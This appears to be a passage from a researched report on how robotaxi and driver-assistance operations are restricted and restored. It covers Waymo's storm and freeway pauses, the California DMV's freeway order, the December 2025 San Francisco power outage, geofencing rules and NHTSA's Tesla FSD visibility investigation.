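The suspension fell on the Monday before Thanksgiving, an awkward day for riders. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, welcomed Waymo's decision and in the same message advised residents to use Monday for errands and holiday travel. The San Francisco Focal's *Waymo Halts San Francisco Robotaxi Service as Powerful Storms, King Tides Approach* (2026) pointed out that residents without cars, and people who had planned to take a robotaxi to an airport or a station, had to find another way to travel. An operator that trusted the forecast's timing more could have run on Monday morning and cleared the streets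 that evening, but it would have had less room for error if the storm came early.

Some of the forecast hazard arrived. On Tuesday evening Maxwell reported that the king tides had broken a November record and that more flooding was expected on Wednesday. This is good evidence that the forecast was sound, but it doesn't show how many Waymo cars would have got stuck.

According to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026), Lurie described the pause as indefinite. Waymo gave no return date when it announced the pause, so riders could not tell whether they would lose service for two days or the whole holiday week.

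The last firm information about the permanent repair comes from NHTSA's letter of 11 May, which demanded an amended report. Waymo did not rely on its cars' own handling of water during either storm, whatever software safeguards it had added by November.

### Detection, alerts and forecasts compared

Waymo's record contains three kinds of signal that can lead a car or a company to act on a flood.

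| Signal | Warning time | How it can miss | Service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's own detection | Seconds | The car fails to see the water, misjudges its depth or, as in San Antonio, sees it and drives on | At best, a detour for one car |
| An official alert | Up to hours; none in Atlanta | Streets flood before the alert, or outside the area it covers | Part of a day across the Bay Area at Christmas 2025 |
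| A forecast | About a day before the heavy rain in November 2026 | The storm comes early, or is worse than predicted | A whole region, with no end date announced |

The car's own detection is the most precise because it concerns the water actually on the road. Riders are little affected, since other cars can keep driving elsewhere. But detection comes so late that the car can only stop or turn round, and even one stopped car can be a nuisance. Other cars could get more warning if the operator closed that road to the fleet after a single car reported the flood.

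An official alert draws on rain gauges, radar and forecasters that no single car has. But the weather service writes alerts for the public over fairly wide areas, and a blocked drain or a low underpass can flood one street while the next stays passable. Atlanta showed the danger of treating the absence of an alert as evidence that the roads were safe. An alert is a good reason to restrict the cars, but a violent storm can justify restrictions even without one.

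Of the three signals, only a forecast gives the operator time to finish trips, warn riders and park hundreds of cars before the rain starts. It also gives the least information about which streets will flood, so an operator relying on it is more likely to close whole cities.

When a forecast triggers a pause in service, it is hard to tell afterwards whether the pause was needed. No cars are out to get stuck, so the company's incident log looks the same either way. Waymo could still compare the streets that flooded with the routes its cars would normally have taken. If few routes crossed flooded streets, the pause was probably too broad. How many needless pauses are acceptable depends on how much worse it is to miss a flood than to pause unnecessarily.

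An operator can also use the signals in sequence. On a forecast, it could stop long trips and move part of the fleet under cover. On an alert or a high rain reading, it could stop service on low-lying roads or across the city. If a car then met water nobody had predicted, it would have to detect the water and stop itself. This last step was the weak one in spring 2026, because the recall concerned how cars responded to water they had detected. On 18 November Waymo followed something like the first two steps, but it did not fully pause service until cars were already stuck.

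### A transport service has to work in bad weather

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, said in a story carried by TTNews that a pause was the responsible choice in the short term. He argued that in the long term a robotaxi service has to run in bad weather because "the world also needs to function in inclement weather".

The argument is strong in the short term. Waymo knew its cars could drive into deep water, had no finished repair and had just seen a narrower restriction fail. Riders could still use buses, trains or cars with human drivers, at least where those were running. Some storms also stop other transport. On the morning of 18 November, San Francisco's airport held flights on the ground until noon, according to The San Francisco Focal. When officials ask everyone to stay at home, a robotaxi company is not unusual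 in stopping for a day.

Whether pausing service is defensible in the long term depends on how often the storms come and how many people rely on the service. If flood risk closes a city's robotaxis on three days a year, they are available more than 99% of the time. At thirty days, availability falls to about 92%, and the closures fall on the days when walking or waiting for a bus is most unpleasant. The Next Web objected that heavy rain is routine in Atlanta and San Antonio, which makes frequent pauses there much harder to defend than an occasional one in San Francisco.

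Suspending service also disrupts more riders as the fleet grows. Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid trips a week in May 2026 and aimed to reach a million by the end of the year. Human taxi drivers decide individually whether to go out in a storm, whereas Waymo can withdraw every car in a region with one decision. This is good for safety, but the remaining taxis and buses have to absorb all its riders at once. That would be harder in a city where robotaxis had replaced most human drivers, because few human-driven taxis would be left.

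Pausing also makes a permanent fix harder, because a fleet that leaves the road whenever streets flood collects little data about flooded streets. Smith said Waymo needed that data and would probably have to get it through a lot of driving, or supervised manual driving, along with more simulation. While the public service is paused, Waymo could send out cars with trained drivers and no passengers to collect the data it needs to shorten the next pause. The drivers could record how water of different depths appears in the sensor data and turn back before it became dangerous.

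## Waymo on freeways: restricted, restored and restricted again by the state

Waymo's cars lost access to freeways three times in 2026 after driving into construction zones. The company imposed the first two restrictions itself and lifted them after making changes. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits that driverless cars need in the state, imposed the third. Because the problem was the cars' driving rather than the weather, someone had to judge whether a repair had worked.

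### Phoenix in April, the Bay Area in May

Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. According to the amended recall report that NHTSA published in July, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April, the day a flood swept away one of the company's cars in San Antonio. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of freeway closures.

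The report does not give the date Waymo lifted these limits or the cities they covered. Waymo cars were on Bay Area freeways on 18 May, so either the limits lasted less than a month or they never applied there.

That day seven cars drove between closure cones into Bay Area freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said that each car's software had put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of the construction zone, had failed to recognise the zone, or both. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quoted a passenger who wrote that the car had gone through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from police.

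The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo could find and address the root causes. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) lists the affected cities as Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami.

The April measures could have worked as intended and still not prevented the May events. A reliable list of closed ramps would have kept the cars out in Phoenix, but the Bay Area cars were already on the freeway, and such a list doesn't stop a car from steering between cones to get away from something else.

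### A software fix and a slow return

On 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 cars, all capable of driving on freeways without a driver. In its acknowledgement of 17 June, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA described the freeway restriction as the interim measure while Waymo developed a remedy. Waymo had started installing the new software on 16 June, and every affected car had it by 29 June.

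According to the report published by NHTSA, the update improved the cars' recognition of freeway construction zones and gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Slowing down is a useful backup because it can reduce the harm done by a car that has already entered a zone by mistake. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned construction and made its remote staff better able to help cars that had entered a zone.

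Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, but paying riders waited about five weeks longer. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the restart for riders on 29 July. Phoenix came first, and a Waymo spokesperson said the Bay Area and Los Angeles would follow within days, as Barmann reported. The recall report doesn't explain the gap, but a staged return, with empty cars or company staff first, would fit the dates.

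### Two November incidents and an order

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. They were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or hold all the traffic behind them, for example while somebody clears debris ahead. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

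On 11 November the DMV restricted both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for public service and one for testing. The order bars driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in California but still allows them on surface streets. The public learned of the order on 17 November, when the DMV said that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety".

Waymo also stopped freeway rides outside California, where the DMV has no authority. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, listed five areas where the company had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. In May Waymo had restricted its own cars within a day, but in November neither Waymo nor the DMV mentioned in its statement any new limit during the six days between the Burlingame closure and the order.

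Waymo and the DMV disagree about how serious the incidents were. A Waymo spokesperson said the encounters on US 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. Potter reports that the company called them "largely isolated incidents" and that in earlier disputes it had claimed 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson said the incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" and that construction workers were present in the zones.

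Waymo's crash record is relevant to whether its cars are safe on average, but it is weak evidence about a rare situation in which a fast car meets people on foot. The recall report and the DMV's statement together describe 16 entries into construction zones, and the absence of injuries is also weak evidence of safety. If the car had a 5% chance of hitting somebody each time, the chance of no injury in all 16 entries would still be 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%.

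The 16 entries were clustered, with five on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three at a single closure near Burlingame. "Isolated" is fair if one counts dates, since the entries fell on only four days. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake, so if one car misreads a layout of cones, the next may well misread it too. Waymo could therefore close a stretch of freeway to the whole fleet as soon as one car enters a construction zone there. Whether that would have stopped the second and third cars at Burlingame depends on how far apart they were, which neither side has disclosed.

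### The power to restrict part of a permit

The DMV had gained the power to impose a limit of this kind less than seven months earlier. On 28 April 2026 it announced rules that let it restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars drive, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). (The same rules let emergency officials order robotaxis out of an area.)

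California DMV's *Order to Adopt* allows these restrictions only in cases that do not require full suspension or revocation of a permit. The DMV may cut the number of cars, shorten their hours, require a test driver or support worker on board, or reduce the operational design domain (ODD) by area, road type or weather. In this legal usage, a regulator can shrink the ODD itself as well as the permitted domain within it.

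The DMV must normally give 30 days' written notice of a restriction, but it can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", so that phrase in the November statement had legal as well as rhetorical force. A company under an immediate restriction has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must arrange within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

The DMV had requested a similar restriction in August 2023, after a robotaxi from Cruise, then a General Motors company, collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. It asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. In October, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian who had been thrown into its path, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits. A California State Assembly paper confirms that the suspension covered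 both Cruise's deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver.

The 2023 arrangement halved Cruise's fleet and depended on the company's consent, although the DMV could threaten suspension if Cruise refused. Halving a fleet makes sense when a regulator suspects a problem but can't yet identify it, although it has the same weakness as Waymo's partial cutback in the November storm. By November 2026 the DMV could tie the hazard to a type of road, so it could remove the cars from those roads and leave the rest of the fleet in service.

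### Why the order covers every freeway

Most of a freeway is not under construction, so a ban on all freeways looks excessive for this hazard. In the notation used earlier for a restriction, the narrower alternative would have been

specification ∧ ¬(freeway ∧ construction zone)

and the DMV instead chose

specification ∧ ¬freeway

A car can follow the second rule using a map, but to follow the first it has to recognise that it is approaching a construction zone, which the cars had failed to do. Waymo could supply the locations from published schedules, but the Phoenix cars drove into zones that had been planned in advance. Schedules also go out of date when a crew starts early or moves its cones.

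The narrower rule also would not have covered the car on Interstate 280, if that traffic break took place on an open stretch of freeway. The two November incidents had different immediate causes, but both happened on freeways.

A mistake is more dangerous on a freeway than in town because the car is moving faster. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 5 m/s², a car needs about 113 metres to stop at 65 mph and about 24 metres at 25 mph. If it notices a worker 50 metres ahead, it can stop in time at 25 mph but not at 65 mph. This helps explain why Waymo could keep driving on surface streets, even though they have roadworks too.

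California also grants permission by road type. Under the state's DMV rules, a company needs an amended permit before its cars may use a type of road that its existing permit doesn't cover. A freeway restriction therefore removes a permission the DMV had granted separately, and everyone can tell which roads it covers.

The drawback of this simplicity is longer trips for riders. Waymo's service area runs about 50 miles from San Francisco down the Peninsula to San Jose. That trip takes 50 minutes on the freeway at an average of 60 mph, but two hours on surface streets at 25 mph, and few people would book it. A short trip across San Francisco may hardly change. The detours also add miles on streets with more pedestrians and cyclists, which could offset part of the safety gain from avoiding freeways.

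The DMV could have restricted Waymo more narrowly. Road crews often close freeway lanes at night, so a limit on hours might have preserved daytime trips. The DMV's statement gives the dates of the November incidents but not the times, so it is unclear whether such a limit would have prevented them. Requiring a trained person on board would have kept every road open, but Waymo would have had to staff each car. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that Waymo would continue to test on freeways this way, with a specialist in the car.

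### What should count as repaired

The three restrictions had different restoration rules.

| Restriction | Who decides when to lift it | Condition for lifting it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Waymo | Operational measures are in place | Seven cars entered Bay Area construction zones on 18 May |
| May 2026 | Waymo | Root causes are identified and addressed | Three cars entered a closure on US 101 on 5 November |
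| November 2026 | The DMV in California, Waymo elsewhere | In California, Waymo shows that its corrective actions are effective | The DMV had given no timetable by 18 November |

The April condition was a list of tasks, and completing them doesn't show how a car will behave at the next construction zone. The May condition was more demanding because it required a diagnosis, but its value depended on how well Waymo identified the causes. The amended recall report describes what the new software was meant to do but includes no test results, so outsiders can't tell how reliably the cars avoided construction zones when Waymo let them back onto freeways.

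The software fix may have helped, even though three cars entered a closure in November. The recall report lists 13 entries into construction zones between November 2025, when Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in Los Angeles, and 18 May. The DMV's statement mentions three in the four and a half months after freeway driving resumed. That is consistent with a real improvement, but the comparison is rough without the number of freeway miles in each period. Neither Waymo nor the DMV has explained how the three cars got into the closure, so the cause may have been the old fault or a new one.

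The dates show that a few quiet months prove little. Public freeway trips began about five months before the first event in the recall report, and the quiet period after the fix was slightly shorter. None of the events in the report had happened by March 2026, so that list would have shown no sign of the defect at the time.

A standard calculation gives an idea of how much evidence would be enough. Suppose a car has a probability *p* of wrongly entering each closure it meets, and the fleet passes *n* closures without a mistake. The highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this record, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

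(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean passes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 clean passes. The formula assumes that each pass is an independent test. If a hundred cars pass the same cones, that is closer to one test than to a hundred, so Waymo should count different closures and not just cars. Cars with specialists on board can seek out construction zones and build up this record faster than ordinary trips would. Simulation can add many more layouts of cones and signs, but only those its designers think to include.

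Before its cars can return to California freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that they detect and safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations" within their operational design domain, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*. The DMV now judges that evidence, which avoids the problem of a company deciding when its own restriction should end.

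The restoration rule's wider scope also matters, because a rule limited to the last incident would have encouraged another narrow fix. Waymo's June software had improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, which does not cover a traffic break on an open freeway.

But "other roadway situations" is not clearly defined, and the rules set no threshold for passing. The company submits data on how it has dealt with the deficiencies, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. An agency that wanted to avoid all blame could withhold its approval for a long time. With a published target, such as driving past a set number of different closures without entering one, Waymo would know what to aim for and others could check the decision.

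In Phoenix, Miami and Austin, Waymo imposed the pause voluntarily and can end it without the DMV's agreement. If Waymo reopened Phoenix first, as it did in July, the DMV would have to decide how much weight to give driving in Arizona. For driverless trucks, the DMV already accepts some test miles from other states if the two domains have similar road types, speeds, climate, signs and markings, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. By that standard, miles driven without incident on Phoenix freeways would be useful evidence, but they could not establish how the cars handle a Bay Area lane closure, where the April measures had already proved too narrow.

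## The San Francisco power cut and emergency exclusion zones

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation run by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Hundreds of Waymo cars drove through the affected area that day, and in the evening many stopped in traffic and waited for help. Cars already on the road when an operator closes an area need a safe fallback.

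### Waiting at a dark traffic light

Waymo (2026) gives the most detailed account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi passenger services. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes a car first requests confirmation from Waymo's remote staff that it may go, and it stays stopped until someone answers. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was young, and they had worked in smaller outages.

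Some lights were out by noon. Waymo reported no notable trouble for several hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended rides and stepped up efforts to park the cars or bring them in.

Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reported. The two accounts agree if she was counting from the evening, when KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) places the main blackout. If she was counting from noon, Waymo overlooked hours of warning.

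Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of needing outside help. Both KQED and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but one car can stop several times. Some of the stops also had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders had moved a car twice.

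The fleet also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, so most cars could evidently handle such a junction. The cars that waited for permission caused the trouble. Videos showed them stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). SFCTA reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

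Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one of those calls, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally.

### Why the requests piled up

KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43. That can be enough if each car rarely needs help and the cars need it at unrelated times, but in a power cut hundreds of them request help at once.

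Suppose a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars shares a remote team that can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car sends one request every 100 minutes on average, so the team receives about 8 a minute. If the requests are independent, they will exceed the team's capacity in only about one minute in 10,000, so the team seems to have more than enough staff.

Then the lights go out, and each moving car asks once every 20 minutes. Requests now arrive at 40 a minute, twice as fast as the staff can answer. The number of stopped cars, *B*, at first grows by 20 a minute. Stopped cars make no new requests, so the growth slows, and it ends when the cars still moving ask only as fast as the staff answer:

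(800 − B) / 20 = 20, which gives B = 400

At that point half the fleet is stopped in the street and each car waits 20 minutes. Much of the buildup happens early, with about 160 cars stopped after 10 minutes and about 310 after half an hour. Hiring 50% more staff would still leave 200 cars stopped. Having the cars send requests less often would work better. At one request per car per hour, 13 requests would arrive each minute and the original team could keep up.

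A real jam can be worse than this, because a car that has received its answer may still be stuck behind one that is waiting. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that clearing them might mean freeing particular cars first. Smith speculated that Waymo might have lacked a good system for sorting requests when there were more than its staff could handle.

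The power cut weakened other safeguards too. From about 3 p.m., Waymo was already returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests also slowed its answers on the hotline for first responders. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event makes backups that seem separate fail together.

An earthquake could also take out the mobile network, and then remote staff could not help any car. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should require some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

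### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. On 20 December, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of rides. In the invented example, fewer than 90 cars are stopped after five minutes and about 370 after 55, so an early alert can help a great deal if somebody acts on it.

Waymo can also now mark a region as blacked out. This gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer requests for human checks, which deals with the cause of the backlog. It also removes some of those checks when the streets are unusually confusing. Police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions that evening, and a car that treated such a junction as an ordinary four-way stop could drive against an officer's signal. The filing gives no error rate for cars that cross with fewer checks.

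An operator could also use a marked region to restrict where its cars go. When Waymo resumed service the next day, it excluded only the areas that still had no power. If it had stopped sending cars into the districts without power on Saturday afternoon, riders elsewhere could have kept their service and fewer cars would have needed rescuing.

At the hearing, Waymo also described better training for its hotline staff and a way of ranking urgent problems. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had per car or when it would have more capacity, according to SFCTA. City departments wanted their "avoid the area" notices to feed directly into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to this.

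### The emergency geofencing rule

In 2024, before the outage, California passed Assembly Bill 1777, a law meant to keep driverless cars away from emergencies. Assemblymember Ting's office (2024) presented it as a response to problems with driverless cars in San Francisco. Its main provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, six months after the outage. One of them lets officials impose a *geofence*, a boundary on a map marking an area that driverless cars must leave or avoid.

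The law, as FindLaw reproduces it, gives this power to emergency response officials, including dispatchers, police officers and other first responders. An official can send a message by any common means of communication. The message must identify the place, for instance by address, junction or coordinates, and give an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. The official may extend the duration later. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area identified".

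The law also requires a telephone line on which a remote operator answers officials within 30 seconds. That operator must be able to immobilise a car, move it as an official directs or let the official move it. The 53-minute hold in December would have broken this rule if it had been in force.

The company must issue its instruction within two minutes, but the cars don't have to leave within that time. A car 500 metres from the boundary needs one minute to get out at 30 km/h and six minutes at 5 km/h, and in a jam it may not get out at all. On 20 December, Waymo could have met the deadline even if every car had remained stopped at its junction.

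The California DMV blurred this difference when it announced its regulations, saying that any car already inside a zone "must exit". Companies or others had objected that the draft rules went further than the law, and the DMV changed its definition of an avoidance area in the final rules to match the law. The narrower duty is partly fair, because no company can promise to clear a blocked street in two minutes. But officials at a fire need to know when the last car will be gone, and the law sets no deadline for that.

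The DMV's new rules fill part of the gap by requiring companies to report how long an immobilised car stood in a traffic lane and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But according to the California State Assembly, the rules define a car as immobilised only if somebody had to retrieve it or drive it away, so more than 96% of the stops in the December outage would not be covered.

A state rule reported in October 2026 comes closer to measuring the harm. It penalises companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026). The 40-minute ambulance delay would exceed that limit, but 30 minutes is still a very long time for a patient to wait.

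### The first months under the rule

Three days after the geofencing rule took effect, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Fourth of July fireworks. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic in the Presidio, a large park near the Golden Gate Bridge, and some ran out of power and needed a tow, as ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported. Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that the manual overrides meant for public safety staff had reportedly not worked as designed, according to ABC7's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

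Officials may not yet have had a working channel for geofencing messages that night. A company has 30 business days to set one up after an official asks. If the city had asked on 1 July, Waymo would have had until about mid-August.

For Fleet Week, a naval festival in October, San Francisco restricted Waymo and its competitor Zoox in much of the Marina District, along the Embarcadero and in all of the Presidio. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reported that this was the city's first geofence for the festival, although other large events often have one. *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Waymo could not pick up or drop off riders north of Lombard Street in the Marina.

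The Fleet Week zone was announced days ahead, so Waymo could keep its cars out from the start. The law reserves emergency messages for sudden, unexpected events, when cars may already be inside the zone. As of early December 2026, no news outlet appears to have reported an official using that power, so how well it works in a real emergency is unknown.

### Stopping, driving out or finishing the trip

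A car that is already inside a new exclusion zone can stop where it is, drive out or continue to its rider's destination. During the outage, Waymo also had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. A message from that evening, published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, read "Given congestion pull over may be best at times".

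Stopping in place is the least dangerous option when moving even a short distance could hurt somebody. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 had stopped at first, and it should have stayed where it was. A car should also stop in place when it can no longer detect what is around it or has reached floodwater.

A stop does more harm the longer it lasts and the more cars are involved. Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, and doubts that a car should qualify as Level 4 if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. Stops can also endanger riders. One man said that he was trapped for about ten minutes in a stopped Waymo while two vandals smashed its windscreen, and that he could not get customer service to move it (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). A car that waits for hours can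 run out of power, as some did on the Fourth of July.

Driving out of the zone works well when the zone is small, the roads are clear and the car is working properly, for example when one building is on fire. In the December outage, cars driving out had to pass more traffic lights without power, where they might need to ask remote staff for help again and add to the queue of requests. If all the cars leave at once, they also end up on the same few exit roads.

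Finishing the trip spares the rider a walk through a blacked-out city, and is reasonable while the car can still handle the conditions and the destination is outside the zone. Some trips matter a great deal, and Smith gave ABC7 San Francisco the examples of a janitor going home at night and an emergency room technician on the way to the hospital. But if the streets are so full that ambulances cannot get through, even a car that drives perfectly adds to the congestion.

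Parking out of the way is usually the best choice in a traffic jam, if there is space. On the Fourth of July, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks and blocked it for hours.

On 20 December, the least dangerous course was probably to let cars finish their trips during the afternoon but send no new ones into the districts without power. After remote staff began answering more slowly at about 5 p.m., each car waiting for an answer should have pulled over at the nearest free kerb. Cars would have to be able to do this without asking the staff, because a fallback that needs their answer fails when they are overloaded.

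## Tesla's detection of poor visibility

A Tesla running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, depends on the person in the driver's seat, whereas a stranded Waymo car depends on remote staff. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates by itself, but Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) describes it as a Level 2 driver assistance system, which means the driver must watch the road the whole time and take over when necessary.

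When visibility drops, the software can warn the driver, and it can disengage and hand back control. The trip may continue on the same road, so this restriction means only a few minutes of ordinary driving for the user. Whether the handover is safe depends on how early the warning comes and how ready the driver is.

The driver also decides where and when to use FSD. NHTSA wrote in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) that drivers in several crashes may not have known that this choice was theirs.

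### The degradation detection system

In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar from its driver assistance and rely on cameras alone. At the same time, it introduced a *degradation detection system*, software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. Tesla installed it on new cars and sent it to existing ones as an update, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

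Little is public about how the system works. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its explanation of how FSD handles reduced visibility confidential, arguing that competitors could exploit it. A later response was entirely confidential, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked for the training data size and classification threshold of two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". This suggests that each is a trained classifier that scores the camera images and responds when the score crosses the threshold. A more sensitive threshold would detect fog more often but also interrupt more drives in good conditions.

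NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have wanted to annoy drivers less, since people learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often, but a driver who isn't looking at the screen can miss a silent warning. NHTSA noted that, to fix its older Autopilot system, Tesla had made the text telling drivers to pay attention more prominent by enlarging it and, on two models, moving it higher on the screen.

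### The federal investigation

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024 after reports of four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. It is also examining six more recent incidents. An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or presses for a recall, according to the electric-car news site Electrek (2026).

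In 2024 NHTSA was investigating whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026 the alleged defect was that FSD failed to detect that it was degraded and to warn the driver. A Level 2 system doesn't have to drive through thick fog, but it does have to detect the fog to hand back control in time.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings where the warning came late or not at all. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

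The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. Tesla estimated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. The update would probably not have changed the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about both the original and the updated system.

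There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In a separate audit, NHTSA (2025) found that Tesla had reported many crashes several months late, although most reports were due within one or five days. Tesla blamed a data-collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

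Even a complete count of crashes would not show whether FSD is more dangerous in fog than a human driver, because that comparison also requires the number of miles FSD drives in poor visibility and a comparable crash rate for people. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by weather. The public evidence is much stronger that warnings came late or not at all in particular crashes.

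Tesla holds that the driver remains responsible. In April 2024 the company told NHTSA that its manual, screen messages and instructional video make clear that the car is not autonomous and that drivers must stay vigilant and in full control. On this view, the visibility warning is an extra aid for a driver who should already have noticed the fog.

NHTSA objects that Tesla's publicity encourages drivers to rely on FSD in poor visibility. In its 2026 request, the agency lists a Tesla post stating that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and a post by Elon Musk, the chief executive, stating that FSD can operate in all conditions. NHTSA asked whether these statements match the system's abilities. Drivers who believe them have little reason to take over when fog appears.

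Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on crash data, design changes and driver alerts (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). As of early December 2026, neither NHTSA nor Tesla appears to have announced a recall or an end to the case.

### The delays within a trigger

In its July 2026 request, NHTSA asked Tesla to time each stage of the system's response separately, because a warning to the driver could come well before a crash or only at the moment of impact. The agency asked how long the system takes to recognise a condition after it comes into view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, when it alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages.

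The table uses invented delays for a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and adds the driver's own response.

| Event | Delay since previous event | Total distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Fog comes into view | – | 0 m |
| System recognises the fog | 2.0 s | 60 m |
| System decides to hand over | 0.5 s | 75 m |
| Car alerts the driver | 0.5 s | 90 m |
| System disengages | 2.0 s | 150 m |
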